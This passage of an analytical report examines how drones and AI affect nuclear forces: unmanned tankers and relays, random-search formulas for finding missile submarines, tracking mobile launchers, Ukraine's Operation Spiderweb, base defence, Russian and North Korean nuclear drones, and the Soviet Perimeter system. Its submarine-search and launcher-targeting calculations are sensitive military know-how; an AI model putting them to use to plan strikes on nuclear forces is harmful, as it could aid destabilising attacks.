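Unmanned refuelling has advanced further, but current designs do not suit bombers. In June 2021 a prototype of the US Navy's MQ-25 became the first unmanned aircraft to refuel a crewed one in flight. The Navy wants the MQ-25 to deliver about 15,000 pounds of fuel to fighters 500 nautical miles from their carrier. A B-52 holds roughly 312,000 pounds, so one delivery would supply about 5% of its capacity. The MQ-25 also could not connect to American bombers, because it trails a hose and they take fuel through a rigid boom.

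An unmanned tanker for bombers would have to be a much larger aircraft, or an existing tanker converted to fly without a crew. It would mainly keep tanker crews out of danger when refuelling close to enemy defences. But a bomber that fails to refuel may have to abandon its mission, so planners would want a spare tanker within reach. France, whose nuclear missions also depend on refuelling, is still replacing its old tankers with crewed ones.

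### Relaying orders and watching missile fields

A drone at high altitude can connect radios that are too far apart to reach each other directly. From 18 kilometres up, the radio horizon is about 550 kilometres away, so one drone could link two ground stations up to 1,100 kilometres apart. The US Air Force used Global Hawk drones as relays over Afghanistan to connect troops and aircraft whose radios were incompatible.

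The same method could provide a backup route for nuclear orders to missile bases and bombers if an attack destroyed satellites or ground stations. It would help submarines much less, because only a large drone could carry the wire antennas and powerful transmitters needed to reach submerged boats. The United States is replacing the aircraft that carry this equipment with new crewed ones.

A relay drone needs little autonomy and no authority to issue orders. The usual encryption and code checks would let it pass on an order without being able to read or change it. A breakdown could then stop a valid order from arriving, but it could not start a war. The drone would therefore satisfy the "never" in the always/never rule but weaken the "always", so it makes more sense as an extra route than as a replacement for an existing one. A drone that people or software could use to create orders would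 be far more dangerous.

Guarding missile bases is simpler. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos scattered over some 80,000 square kilometres of the Great Plains, an area about the size of Austria. Guards patrol by road and helicopter, and they may drive a long way to a silo only to find that an animal at the fence set off the alarm. A drone kept nearby could send pictures within minutes, so the guards could decide whom to send. American security units have tried small drones, but regular drone patrols across whole missile fields still appear to be a proposal.

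Russia's Typhoon-M, an armoured vehicle that protects mobile missile convoys from saboteurs, carries a small reconnaissance drone to check the surroundings. Such drones are more useful for mobile launchers than for silos, because launchers travel along roads that their guards cannot watch all the time. But they also expose launchers to greater risk, since a drone circling over a forest may reveal that a launcher is hidden below, and an opponent who intercepted its video could learn the route. In bad weather, or if the drone crashes, the guards can still search on foot and by vehicle, provided commanders have not cut the number of guards because they had the drone.

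## Finding and attacking nuclear forces with AI and drones

Submarines and mobile missiles survive mainly because an attacker does not know where they are. A drone that can guard a missile submarine could also search for one, and software that spots intruders near a mobile missile could help an opponent find the missile. Better searching could therefore weaken a country's second-strike capability even without an attack. Among nuclear forces, though, drones have so far done the most damage to bombers parked in the open at known airfields.

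### How many drones would find a submarine

A standard formula gives the chance that drones moving at random through an area of sea will find a submarine hiding there:

P = 1 − exp(−nWvt/A)

- P is the chance of finding the submarine.
- n is the number of drones.
- W is the detection width, the width of the strip each drone searches as it moves. A drone that can detect a submarine one kilometre away on either side has a detection width of two kilometres.
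- v is the drones' speed.
- t is the length of the search.
- A is the area in which the submarine could be.
- exp is the exponential function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets.

American naval mathematicians worked out this kind of formula during the Second World War to hunt submarines. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Review of Search Theory* (2001) covers the same problem in searches for people lost at sea.

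Suppose a submarine is somewhere in one million square kilometres of ocean, and drones move at random to look for it, each travelling at 5 kilometres an hour and detecting submarines within a strip 2 kilometres wide. In ten days, one drone searches 2,400 square kilometres. A hundred drones search a total equal to 24% of the area, but some of their paths overlap, so their chance of finding the submarine is about 21%. A thousand drones search the equivalent of 2.4 times the whole area but still miss about 9% of it, so their chance is about 91%.

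| Drones | Chance of finding a given submarine | Chance of finding all four submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 70% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 97% |

The last column matters most to a government planning a disarming strike against four submarines at sea. With 1,000 drones, it would have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one submarine. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, though the navy may have loaded only four per missile. One missed Borei could therefore retaliate with 64 to 96 warheads.

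A country with a small fleet is in a weaker position. Britain has four missile submarines but normally keeps only one on patrol, and an attacker would already know roughly where to find the others. Attacking a submarine in port is far easier than finding one in the open ocean, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association. The relevant figure for Britain is therefore closer to the 91% than to the 68%.

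### What the formula leaves out

Several of the calculation's assumptions favor the searcher. One is that a drone always detects a submarine within range. If drones detected only half the submarines within range, 1,000 drones would do no better than 500 perfect ones, and the chance of finding all four submarines would fall from 68% to 24%.

It also assumes that the submarine does nothing to avoid the drones. A submarine can usually hear a drone's active sonar from further away than the drone can hear the echo, so the crew could steer around it. A submarine that moved without noticing the drones would be slightly easier to find than one that stayed still, because it would run into more of them.

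The formula also assumes that each drone's search succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely, because a layer of warm water that bends sound away from one drone would do the same to its neighbours. Multiplying the chances for four submarines has a similar weakness, because a navy that has found a good way to hide one submarine will probably use it for all of them.

Assuming that the drones move randomly, by contrast, makes the search look harder than it need be. A navy could send its drones along parallel lanes to avoid covering the same water twice, and begin where intelligence suggested a submarine might be. In a perfectly organised search, 500 drones could cover the whole area and find a submarine that stayed still, but a moving submarine could enter a lane they had already searched.

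The least certain number is the detection width, which has as much effect as the number of drones. With a width of 20 kilometres, 100 drones would have a 91% chance of finding a given submarine. With a width of 200 metres, even 1,000 drones would have only a 21% chance. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* puts the expected detection range of advanced systems at tens to thousands of kilometres, depending on the ocean and other factors, but notes that little information is public. The work it cites as an example dates from 1995. The longer ranges would presumably need large, powerful sonars that small battery-powered drones cannot carry.

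### Why finding a submarine is not enough

Stefanick (2025) defines strategic anti-submarine warfare as locating, identifying, tracking and potentially destroying missile submarines at sea. The search formula covers only locating them.

Identifying contacts would take a great deal of work. In the example with 1,000 drones, each submarine comes within range of a drone an average of 2.4 times in ten days, so four submarines would produce about ten real contacts. If each drone also mistook a whale, a wreck or a fishing boat for a submarine once in that time, there would be 1,000 false contacts, and only about one contact in a hundred would be real. Adding drones would not improve this proportion, because false contacts would increase along with real ones, but better software would. If AI removed 90% of the false contacts without losing any real ones, about one in eleven of the remaining contacts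 would be a submarine.

Tracking is even harder for slow drones. Within about 15 minutes, a submarine patrolling quietly at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) would be out of range of a drone following it at 5 kilometres an hour. With 1,000 drones spread evenly over the area, the next one would typically be hours away. The first drone would also have to surface or find some other way to report. If an aircraft arrived three hours later, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,300 square kilometres.

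Brixey-Williams (2016) argued that a state that had located a submarine could probably follow it for at least the rest of its patrol. That would require faster drones, or enough drones for one to take over tracking from another. In the example, the drones together can detect submarines in only about 0.3% of the area at any moment, so finding all four at some point during ten days does not mean knowing where all four are at the same time.

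An attacker would need to know where all of the enemy's submarines were at the same time. If it sank one and was still looking for the others two days later, it would have started a nuclear crisis, or a war, with most of the enemy's missiles still at sea.

### The argument over transparent oceans

Ocean transparency is the idea that sensors could eventually make the sea so easy to search that submarines could no longer hide. Baker (2024) writes in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that drones that can track American missile submarines are a matter of "when", not "if".

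The case for transparency is partly that navies can afford to lose drones. A crewed ship or submarine that uses active sonar reveals its position, which may get its crew killed. A drone reveals its position too, but has no crew. CSIS describes SHARK, a DARPA-sponsored drone designed to find and follow quiet submarines with active sonar. A related programme developed passive listening devices that a navy can drop in the ocean and leave there. Baker adds that AI could combine sonar with other clues, such as the small disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The submarine could not use active sonar to look for drones without giving itself away.

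The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, suggests that unmanned forces could concentrate on an opponent's home waters and on choke points, the narrow passages that submarines must use, rather than search the open ocean. Fifty stationary drones, each with a detection width of two kilometres, could form a complete line across a strait 100 kilometres wide. In the open ocean, 100 drones would have only a 21% chance of finding a given submarine in ten days. Once a submarine crossed the line, a fast attack submarine could pursue it.

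Sceptics reply that the sea is the main obstacle to finding submarines. Gates (2016), in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?*, argues that few of the sensors that drones carry could detect a deeply submerged submarine. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, and a hull's magnetic disturbance is too weak to detect from far away. Sound is the remaining option, but navies have spent decades making submarines quieter. AI can pick out a faint signal from noise only if the signal reaches the sensor.

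Lord Boyce, a former head of the British navy whom Brixey-Williams quotes, likewise thought it unlikely that even future sensors could locate or track a submarine effectively in so vast an ocean. Brixey-Williams answered that submarines do sometimes meet by accident. In 2009, the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard collided with the French Le Triomphant in the Atlantic. But the collision also supports Boyce's view, because the submarines were two of the world's most advanced and apparently neither crew detected the other in time.

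The proposed drone fleets would also need people and bases. Furgolle warns that complex maintenance and the need for skilled staff could limit how many drones a navy can use. Baker concedes that the drones need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar, and says that sending data from deep water in real time is "a distant aspiration".

The sceptics currently have the better argument about the open ocean. No navy has publicly shown that drones can follow a modern missile submarine through a whole patrol, although a navy that could do so would have good reason to keep it secret. The case that submarines can be tracked is stronger near ports and in narrow passages, and against a country with noisy submarines or only one on patrol. Geography also helps Russia, whose submarines can fire from the Barents Sea, close to their northern bases, as one did in an exercise in October 2025. They do not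 have to pass a distant choke point, and hostile drones would have to survive in waters that the Russian navy patrols.

Baker lists quieter engines, sound-absorbing hulls, decoys, jamming and drones that hunt other drones as ways submarine designers can respond, but expects cheap drones to improve faster than crewed submarines. That may be true of the drones' computers and software, but batteries and sonar have generally improved more slowly.

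### Tracking mobile missiles on land

Mobile missile launchers are large trucks that leave their bases in a crisis and move between hiding places. Satellites can photograph them, which makes them much easier to find than submarines at sea, but a photograph is out of date once the truck moves. Whether an attacker can destroy a launcher depends on how often satellites photograph the area, how well software recognises launchers in the images, and how well decoys fool that software.

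The revisit time is the time between two satellite passes over the same place. The table gives the area in which a launcher could be if it left immediately after a photograph and could drive in any direction at 40 kilometres an hour. Roads, rivers and mountains would reduce the area.

| Time since the photograph | Greatest distance travelled | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 km | about 310 km² |
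| 1 hour | 40 km | about 5,000 km² |
| 6 hours | 240 km | about 181,000 km² |

In the late 1990s the Pentagon planned a system called Discoverer II, with 24 radar satellites that together would have revisited the same place about every 15 minutes. Congress stopped funding it in 2000. Private companies have since launched many radar satellites, which can take pictures at night and, as Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* notes, through cloud. In June 2025, analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes used one such picture to identify four destroyed bombers at a Russian airfield. But the picture came two days after the attack and the wrecks were lying in the open, whereas a launcher in a forest or a tunnel is a much harder target.

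Even if photographs showed exactly where a launcher was, it could drive 20 kilometres during the half hour that an ICBM takes to arrive. The attacker would have to strike from closer by, or keep watching the launcher and correct the weapon's course in flight.

More satellites also produce more pictures than people can examine, so image recognition becomes essential. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri tested software that searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for air-defence missile sites. People using it finished in 42 minutes instead of 60 hours, with the same 90% accuracy as an unaided search. Those sites were fixed and had distinctive layouts, whereas a missile truck can look much like any other heavy truck, especially under a cover.

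Decoys make better recognition less useful. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million other trucks, and the software recognises 90% of the launchers in each set of pictures. The country might also build 300 decoys that the software mistakes for launchers equally often. The table shows what proportion of the flagged vehicles would be real launchers.

| Ordinary trucks wrongly flagged | Without decoys | With 300 decoys |
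|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 20% |

With poor software, the decoys hardly matter, because ordinary trucks already cause most of the false alarms. When the software improves tenfold, decoys become the main source of confusion, and short revisit times would again help an attacker. If satellites could follow each vehicle from the moment it left its base, analysts might learn which ones behaved like real launchers. The defender could respond by sending the decoys out with the launchers or parking both under the same roof.

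The software in this example also misses ten launchers in each set of pictures. A second set would reduce the number missed to one if the misses were random, but a launcher in a tunnel would not appear in either set.

Wartime experience suggests that mobile missile launchers are difficult to find and destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircrews hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missiles sighted launch positions on 42 occasions but identified a target well enough to bomb it on only eight, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the war. Sensors have improved greatly since then. Yet in October 2026, about eight months after the United States began using AI to select targets in Iran, *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases* (Turse, 2026) reported new Iranian attacks on bases in Bahrain and Qatar. This is only indirect evidence about mobile launchers, since Iran has used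 drones as well as missiles, but it suggests that AI had not enabled the United States to find and destroy everything Iran could fire.

Large reconnaissance drones can watch one area continuously, which satellites in low orbits cannot. The drones would be most useful against a small country with weak air defences. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, while Russia covers about 17 million and its air defences would shoot at any drone that crossed the border. AI is therefore likely to threaten small mobile forces first.

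Air defences might also use AI to find stealth bombers in flight. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability* summarises a 2025 study by Major Joseph Boben, who found that AI could help radars separate the weak reflection of a B-2 or B-21 from background noise. But he expected stealth to remain useful, partly because the software needs a lot of training data and an opponent can deceive it. Few countries have many radar recordings of American stealth bombers to train it on.

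### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers with small drones launched from inside Russia. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had spent a year and a half preparing the attack, called Operation Spiderweb. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that the SBU smuggled 117 drones into Russia and launched them from commercial trucks parked near the airfields. They were first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using live video from an onboard camera.

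The drones struck four air bases and destroyed aircraft at two of them, Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the far north. Distance had protected both from most Ukrainian weapons. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* lists a fifth target, Ukrainka in Russia's far east, where the attack seems to have failed.

AI had a supporting role. The SBU said in a statement quoted in TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* that the drones combined AI with human control and that some switched modes when they lost their signal. TWZ could not confirm this. If it is true, jamming the link between pilot and drone would not have stopped every attack.

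Estimates of the damage differ widely, partly because some count damaged aircraft and others count only destroyed ones. Ukraine at first claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten, while Russia's deputy foreign minister said the aircraft were damaged but not destroyed (*Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says*, 2025). Missile Matters cites a Janes count of at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged.

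The best-supported estimate is that the attack destroyed about 12 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, used officials' statements and analyses of satellite images to estimate that it destroyed 11 bombers and one transport plane. Seven of the bombers were strategic Tu-95MSs, and the other four were shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Liang found no evidence that the attack destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other type of strategic bomber. A year later Kristensen and colleagues also counted seven destroyed Tu-95s, four at Olenya and three at Belaya, with one more reportedly damaged.

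The loss hurt Russia's bomber force but did little to reduce its ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia still has about 60 strategic bombers in active service. The bombers' bases hold about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, and the rest are on land-based missiles and submarines. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime. Some of the aircraft at Olenya were evidently preparing for the conventional war, since a video described by Janes shows a drone flying under a Tu-95 that was carrying a Kh-101 conventional cruise missile.

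Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional conflict, because Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. One raid is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. It destroyed only a small part of Russia's nuclear force, and Russian leaders might have reacted differently if it had sunk several missile submarines in port or if the United States had launched it.

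The raid had a larger effect on where Russia keeps its bombers. Satellite images analysed by Kristensen and colleagues show most Tu-95s at Ukrainka, with only one or two at each of three other bases. Russia has dispersed its Tu-160s and no longer keeps any at Belaya. Since 2022, Ukrainian drones had already led Russia to move most bombers away from Engels, one of its two main bomber bases. At Ukrainka, in Russia's far east, the Tu-95s are beyond the range of most Ukrainian weapons, but they are concentrated at a base that Ukraine has apparently already tried to attack from a truck.

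### Drones over nuclear bases

Spiderweb alarmed American commanders because their bombers are also parked in the open. In the Washington Examiner's *STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’* (2026), the official said that the command's leaders were still discussing the operation more than a year later. The United States keeps its nuclear bombers at three main bases, so a few successful raids could do more damage to its bomber force than Ukraine did to Russia's.

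The satellites and radars that warn of missile attacks would not detect small drones launched from a truck a few kilometres from the runway, so bomber crews might have only minutes, or no time, to react.

In March 2026, unidentified drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where B-52 bombers are based, for a week. According to DroneXL (2026), investigators had not publicly identified anyone responsible by April. Without knowing who the operator is, it is hard to tell whether such flights are spying, preparation for an attack, harassment or a hobby. Even a harmless flight can give its operator useful information, such as how quickly the guards react.

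Incidents in Britain that autumn were just as difficult to interpret. In September, police arrested five men near RAF Fairford, the preferred European base for American bombers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Iran had probably backed the suspected plot, which Iran denied. *US removes bombers from UK base at centre of suspected Iranian plot* (Herbst-Bayliss and Young, 2026) reports that a week after the arrests, the United States had removed its B-1 bombers. Police released the men on bail, and the incident remained largely unexplained, so it is not clear that the plot involved drones. The B-1 no longer carries nuclear weapons, but *US forces repelled drones at British air base* (Slayton, 2026) reports that B-2s and B-52s, which do, also left.

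Slayton also describes an incident on 13 November at RAF Lakenheath, a British fighter base that the US Air Force operates. American forces used counter-drone equipment against about half a dozen drones. The Financial Times reported that officials suspected Iran, but neither the US nor the British government recovered a drone, and nobody has established whether the drones were armed. Some analysts suspect that the United States has been storing nuclear bombs at the base again since 2025.

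Small drones threaten some nuclear forces more than others. A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive can destroy a fueled bomber or damage a radar antenna, but it cannot break open a hardened missile silo or reach a submarine at sea. Mobile launchers outside their shelters and submarines in port are more exposed than silos. In 2025, Russia reportedly put up anti-drone nets at its Rybachy submarine base on the Pacific coast.

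### Defending the bases

Guards often have only a minute or two to detect a small drone, decide whether it is a threat and stop it. On radar, a small drone can look like a bird. Machine learning can help tell them apart, because every base can record thousands of birds and test drones as training data. But a program trained only on familiar drones might miss a new design.

Jamming is the simplest way to stop a drone that depends on a pilot or satellite navigation. It works poorly against a drone that can recognise an aircraft with its own camera and finish the attack alone. Guns, interceptor drones and lasers can stop both kinds, but bullets and wreckage can fall on nearby houses, and most weapons can engage only a few drones at once. A defence that stopped 90% of 117 drones would still let about 12 through.

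In the United States, rules have been as much of a problem as equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General John Hyten, while leading STRATCOM in the late 2010s, issued classified guidance telling young guards what to do if they saw a small drone near a nuclear site. He also told Congress, the magazine reported, that work on both the equipment and the legal authority to use it was moving "too slow." In August 2026, officials told the Washington Examiner that STRATCOM was still examining both policy and capability.

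STRATCOM now has a validated requirement for defences against drones, which means the military has formally agreed that the need exists. Validation does not provide funding or put equipment at any base, and the published plans give little idea of when each nuclear base will have a full defence.

Physical protection could come sooner. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was "hardening every installation on American soil" against sabotage and drones. Turse reports that the Pentagon has asked for advice on new protective materials, but also that it has a habit of exaggerating threats to get funding. Trevithick (2026), in *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat*, argues that the Air Force might not invest in proper cover for its aircraft until a disaster forces it to.

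Nets and light shelters cost less than concrete shelters and can stop a small drone or make it explode too early, although they would do little against a missile. They also hide which parking places are occupied, so an attacker might waste drones on empty ones. Bombers are harder to shelter because they are so large; a B-52 has a wingspan of 56 metres. The shelter must also open quickly, because the bomber may have only minutes to take off after a missile warning.

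## Nuclear-armed drones and automatic retaliation

Most drones used around nuclear forces carry sensors, fuel or conventional explosives, but Russia and North Korea have announced drones that carry nuclear warheads. A leader still orders the launch of a nuclear drone, but nobody is aboard who could turn it back. The Soviet Union also built a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed its leaders. With automatic retaliation, the launch order itself can go out without a leader.

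### Poseidon and Burevestnik

In 2018 President Putin announced two weapons powered by small nuclear reactors. Poseidon is a large underwater drone for attacking coasts. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, in effect an unmanned aircraft that flies one way. A reactor gives both a much longer range than a battery or fuel tank could, so they can take long detours around an opponent's defences.

Dawn's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* reports that Putin presents Poseidon and Burevestnik as a response to American missile defences. The interceptors that protect the United States against ICBMs hit warheads in space, where neither weapon goes. But Russia hardly needs new weapons to get past those interceptors today. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,600 warheads deployed on ballistic missiles, and the United States has only a few dozen of the interceptors.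 CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* concludes that Russia could attack the United States in strength with or without the new weapons. They make more sense as insurance against better future defences, which Russian leaders have long feared.

Little is publicly known about Poseidon's tests. Putin said that a submarine launched a Poseidon on 28 October 2025 and that its reactor then ran for "a certain amount of time" (Lachter and Hagstrom, 2025, *Putin hails successful test of nuclear-powered underwater torpedo*). If so, the launch and the reactor start-up worked. He gave no distance, depth or speed, so his statement is not evidence that a Poseidon can cross an ocean.

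Outside estimates put Poseidon's speed at over 50 knots (93 kilometres an hour) and its warhead at about two megatons, roughly 130 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Some reports claim 100 megatons. 38 North's *North Korea’s New “Unmanned Underwater Nuclear Attack Craft”* (2023) notes that even a warhead of that size could not create the radioactive tsunami often associated with the weapon.

General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, said the nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in a test on 21 October 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Successfully Tested Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Missile* (2025). That is an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, the speed of an airliner. Gerasimov also claimed "guaranteed precision" against protected targets, but published no results. In *Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise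 Missile Long-Range Test Claimed By Russia*, TWZ said it could not confirm the flight.

The University of Padova Human Rights Centre counts 13 failures in earlier tests, and in August 2019 an accident linked to the programme killed several people in the Arctic. A crash during a test can also scatter radioactive material from the reactor, a risk that an ordinary missile's engine does not pose.

If Burevestnik works, it would be hard to detect but not hard to shoot down. A missile flying 50 metres above the ground would stay below the horizon of a radar on a 20-metre mast until it was about 48 kilometres away, some three minutes before reaching the radar. A radar aircraft could detect the missile from much further away, and a fighter could catch it.

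Putin has ordered the military to prepare the infrastructure for putting Burevestnik into service, according to The Moscow Times' *What We Know About Russia's Latest Test* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *Russia tests nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, Moscow claims* reports that American researchers have identified a possible launch site beside a warhead store. But in August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still listed both weapons as under development by Russia.

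### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea unveiled an underwater drone called Haeil, or "tsunami", in March 2023. State media said the drone was meant to attack ports and groups of warships, and reported two tests that month. In one, it supposedly travelled 600 kilometres in about 41 hours before setting off a test warhead. North Korea said it tested another version, Haeil-2, that April. DW's *North Korea says it conducted underwater nuclear drone test* (2024) covers a further claim, which nobody outside the country could verify, about a version called Haeil-5-23.

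38 North considers the claimed range and speed believable for a battery-powered drone, but says this doesn't prove that the weapon exists. South Korea's military judged in 2023 that the programme was at an elementary stage and that the North had probably exaggerated its claims. Daily NK's *North Korea orders trial deployment of nuclear underwater drones in East Sea* later reported that some naval squadrons had orders to operate the drone on a trial basis, but the report relies on one anonymous military source.

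Even a working Haeil would be a poor weapon compared with North Korea's missiles. At about 8 knots, it could not catch a moving warship. Its navigation error might grow by up to 1.85 kilometres a day, or about 3 kilometres over the 41-hour trip, unless it rose to pick up a radio signal. Analysts estimate its warhead at about 10 kilotons. A warhead of that size exploding under water could throw up as much as a million tons of radioactive water and contaminate a port, but it would destroy less than it would in the air.

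Analysts quoted by The Washington Times (2023) disagreed about whether the project made sense. Andrei Lankov thought a drone would be easier to build than a ballistic missile because its warhead does not have to survive atmospheric re-entry. Ankit Panda replied, in effect, that the drone was a bad use of scarce nuclear material, which could go into additional mobile missiles. Panda's objection seems stronger, since North Korea already has missiles that reach the same targets in minutes. The drone's main military advantage is that missile defences cannot stop it.

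### How nuclear drones differ from ballistic missiles

| Weapon | Travel time | Recall after launch | What it has to do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | About 30 minutes | None | Follow a path set before launch |
| Burevestnik | About 15 hours for 14,000 km, by Russia's account | Possible by radio in principle; Russia has published no details | Fly low for hours and avoid defences |
| Poseidon | About three and a half days for 8,000 km at 50 knots | Doubtful, because seawater blocks most radio signals | Navigate under water for days |
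| Haeil | About 41 hours for 600 km, by North Korea's account | Doubtful, especially in wartime | Find a port with little or no outside help |

Neither a ballistic missile nor any of these drones needs modern AI, because a program with fixed rules could follow a stored route. More autonomy would help a drone get around a net or an unexpected patrol, but it would also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict and test.

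Slow travel could make a mistaken launch less dangerous by giving a government hours or days to discover the error, but only if someone can still contact the weapon. If Russia launched a Poseidon on Monday morning and agreed to a ceasefire on Tuesday, a drone that could not receive a recall order would still destroy a port on Thursday night. 38 North doubts that North Korea could reliably cancel a Haeil attack after launch, and expects that the country would lose its land-based means of contacting the drone early in a war. A recall link also creates a weakness, since an opponent who learned to fake the order could stop every drone at sea.

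These weapons are better suited to retaliation than to a first strike because their long journey means they would arrive well after missiles had done most of the damage. 38 North suggests that North Korea might see the Haeil as a last means of retaliating if an attack destroyed its missiles. Yet some supporters of nuclear automation count underwater nuclear drones among the weapons that shorten the time for a response. They are right that a drone could arrive without warning even after a three-day journey, since missile-warning satellites would not detect it. But one undetected drone could destroy a port or a coastal headquarters without threatening the silos or the missile submarines at sea, so the victim would still be able to retaliate.

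### Why nuclear bombers still have crews

A cruise missile has no crew, but the bomber that carries it does, so a government can call off the attack until the missile is released. A government could recall an unmanned bomber only while the radio link worked, and an opponent would try hardest to jam that link during a nuclear war. The bomber's designers would have to decide what it should do after losing contact. If it turned back, an opponent could defeat the whole force by jamming, but if it continued, a radio failure could lead to a nuclear attack that the government had tried to cancel.

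A crew has to solve the same problem, but it can check a doubtful order against codes, look for a fault in the radio and follow procedures that require a valid order before an attack. At least two people also have to cooperate. American surety rules require a person to enter the signal that conveys human intent, which would be harder to satisfy on an aircraft with no crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told Congress that he liked having a person in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions.

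Crews do not catch every mistake. In August 2007 a B-52 crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, because ground staff had loaded the wrong missiles and the crew had not checked them all. The error went unnoticed for about 36 hours. That was a failure of handling, though, and an unmanned aircraft would have carried the missiles too. Removing the crew would also save little in a force of a few dozen expensive bombers, which need pilots for conventional missions anyway.

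### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, in response to the threat of a sudden attack on its leaders. In the late 1970s, American planners were focusing more on Soviet leaders and command posts as targets. If such an attack succeeded, thousands of Soviet warheads might survive with nobody left to order their use.

Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, gave the first detailed public account. He drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, American officials who confirmed key details, and an exercise in November 1984 that American intelligence had tracked. In his account, Perimeter worked in five steps:

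1. In a crisis, the general staff sent a control post a message with part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. Before that, the post could not order a launch.
2. Equipment at the post checked for a break in communication with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it registered both, it assembled a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to special command rockets.
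4. The rockets took off and broadcast the order during a flight of about 30 minutes over the missile fields.
5. The ICBMs that received the order launched, without any action by their local crews.

In the 1984 exercise, a command rocket took off from a test site and relayed the order to an unarmed ICBM in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range on the Pacific coast. The exercise is good evidence that the fourth and fifth steps could work, but much less informative about who or what would have started the process in a war.

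Blair wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a larger human role, in which the system passed authority to an official in a protected bunker, who could then decide whether to launch. An officer who may refuse could stop a launch caused by faulty sensors, while one who merely turns a key when a light comes on adds little protection.

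Two Soviet insiders contradict each other on this point. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records a 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger Dead Hand without anyone needing to push a button. He added that the system was switched off and was meant to be activated only in a crisis.

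Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said in an interview for the same study that he and his staff had designed such an automatic trigger, but that the Soviet Union never built it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Hines and colleagues note the contradiction.

Both records are short summaries based on notes, not transcripts, and describe events from about a decade earlier. Korobushin also had a reason to make the system sound unstoppable, since he was telling an American that a plan to kill Soviet leaders "would have been futile". *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that some former officials doubted that the system was reliable, or even fully deployed. The Soviet Union most likely built the command rockets and a crewed control post, but not the fully automatic trigger. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile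 forces said that Perimeter still existed, but did not explain how it now works.

The United States relied mainly on people to solve the same problem. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions. This relied on more people's judgement but also gave more people the power to start a launch.

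Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely by allowing leaders to wait. According to Korobushin, satellites detected an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military considered it confirmed only when radar tracked the missiles about 14 minutes before impact. A leader who expected to die in the attack might feel obliged to launch within those 14 minutes, but one who trusted Perimeter could switch it on and wait. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and the system would do nothing. But Korobushin also said that the main aim of Soviet designers was to launch as soon as they detected an attack, so Perimeter supplemented launch on warning.

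### The credibility argument for automation

Perimeter was meant to guarantee that the Soviet Union could retaliate. A separate argument for automation is about whether a government would carry out its threat. Suppose Russia invades a small NATO country and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the alliance fights back. Carrying out the threat could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia, so NATO has reason to think Russian leaders would back down at the last moment.

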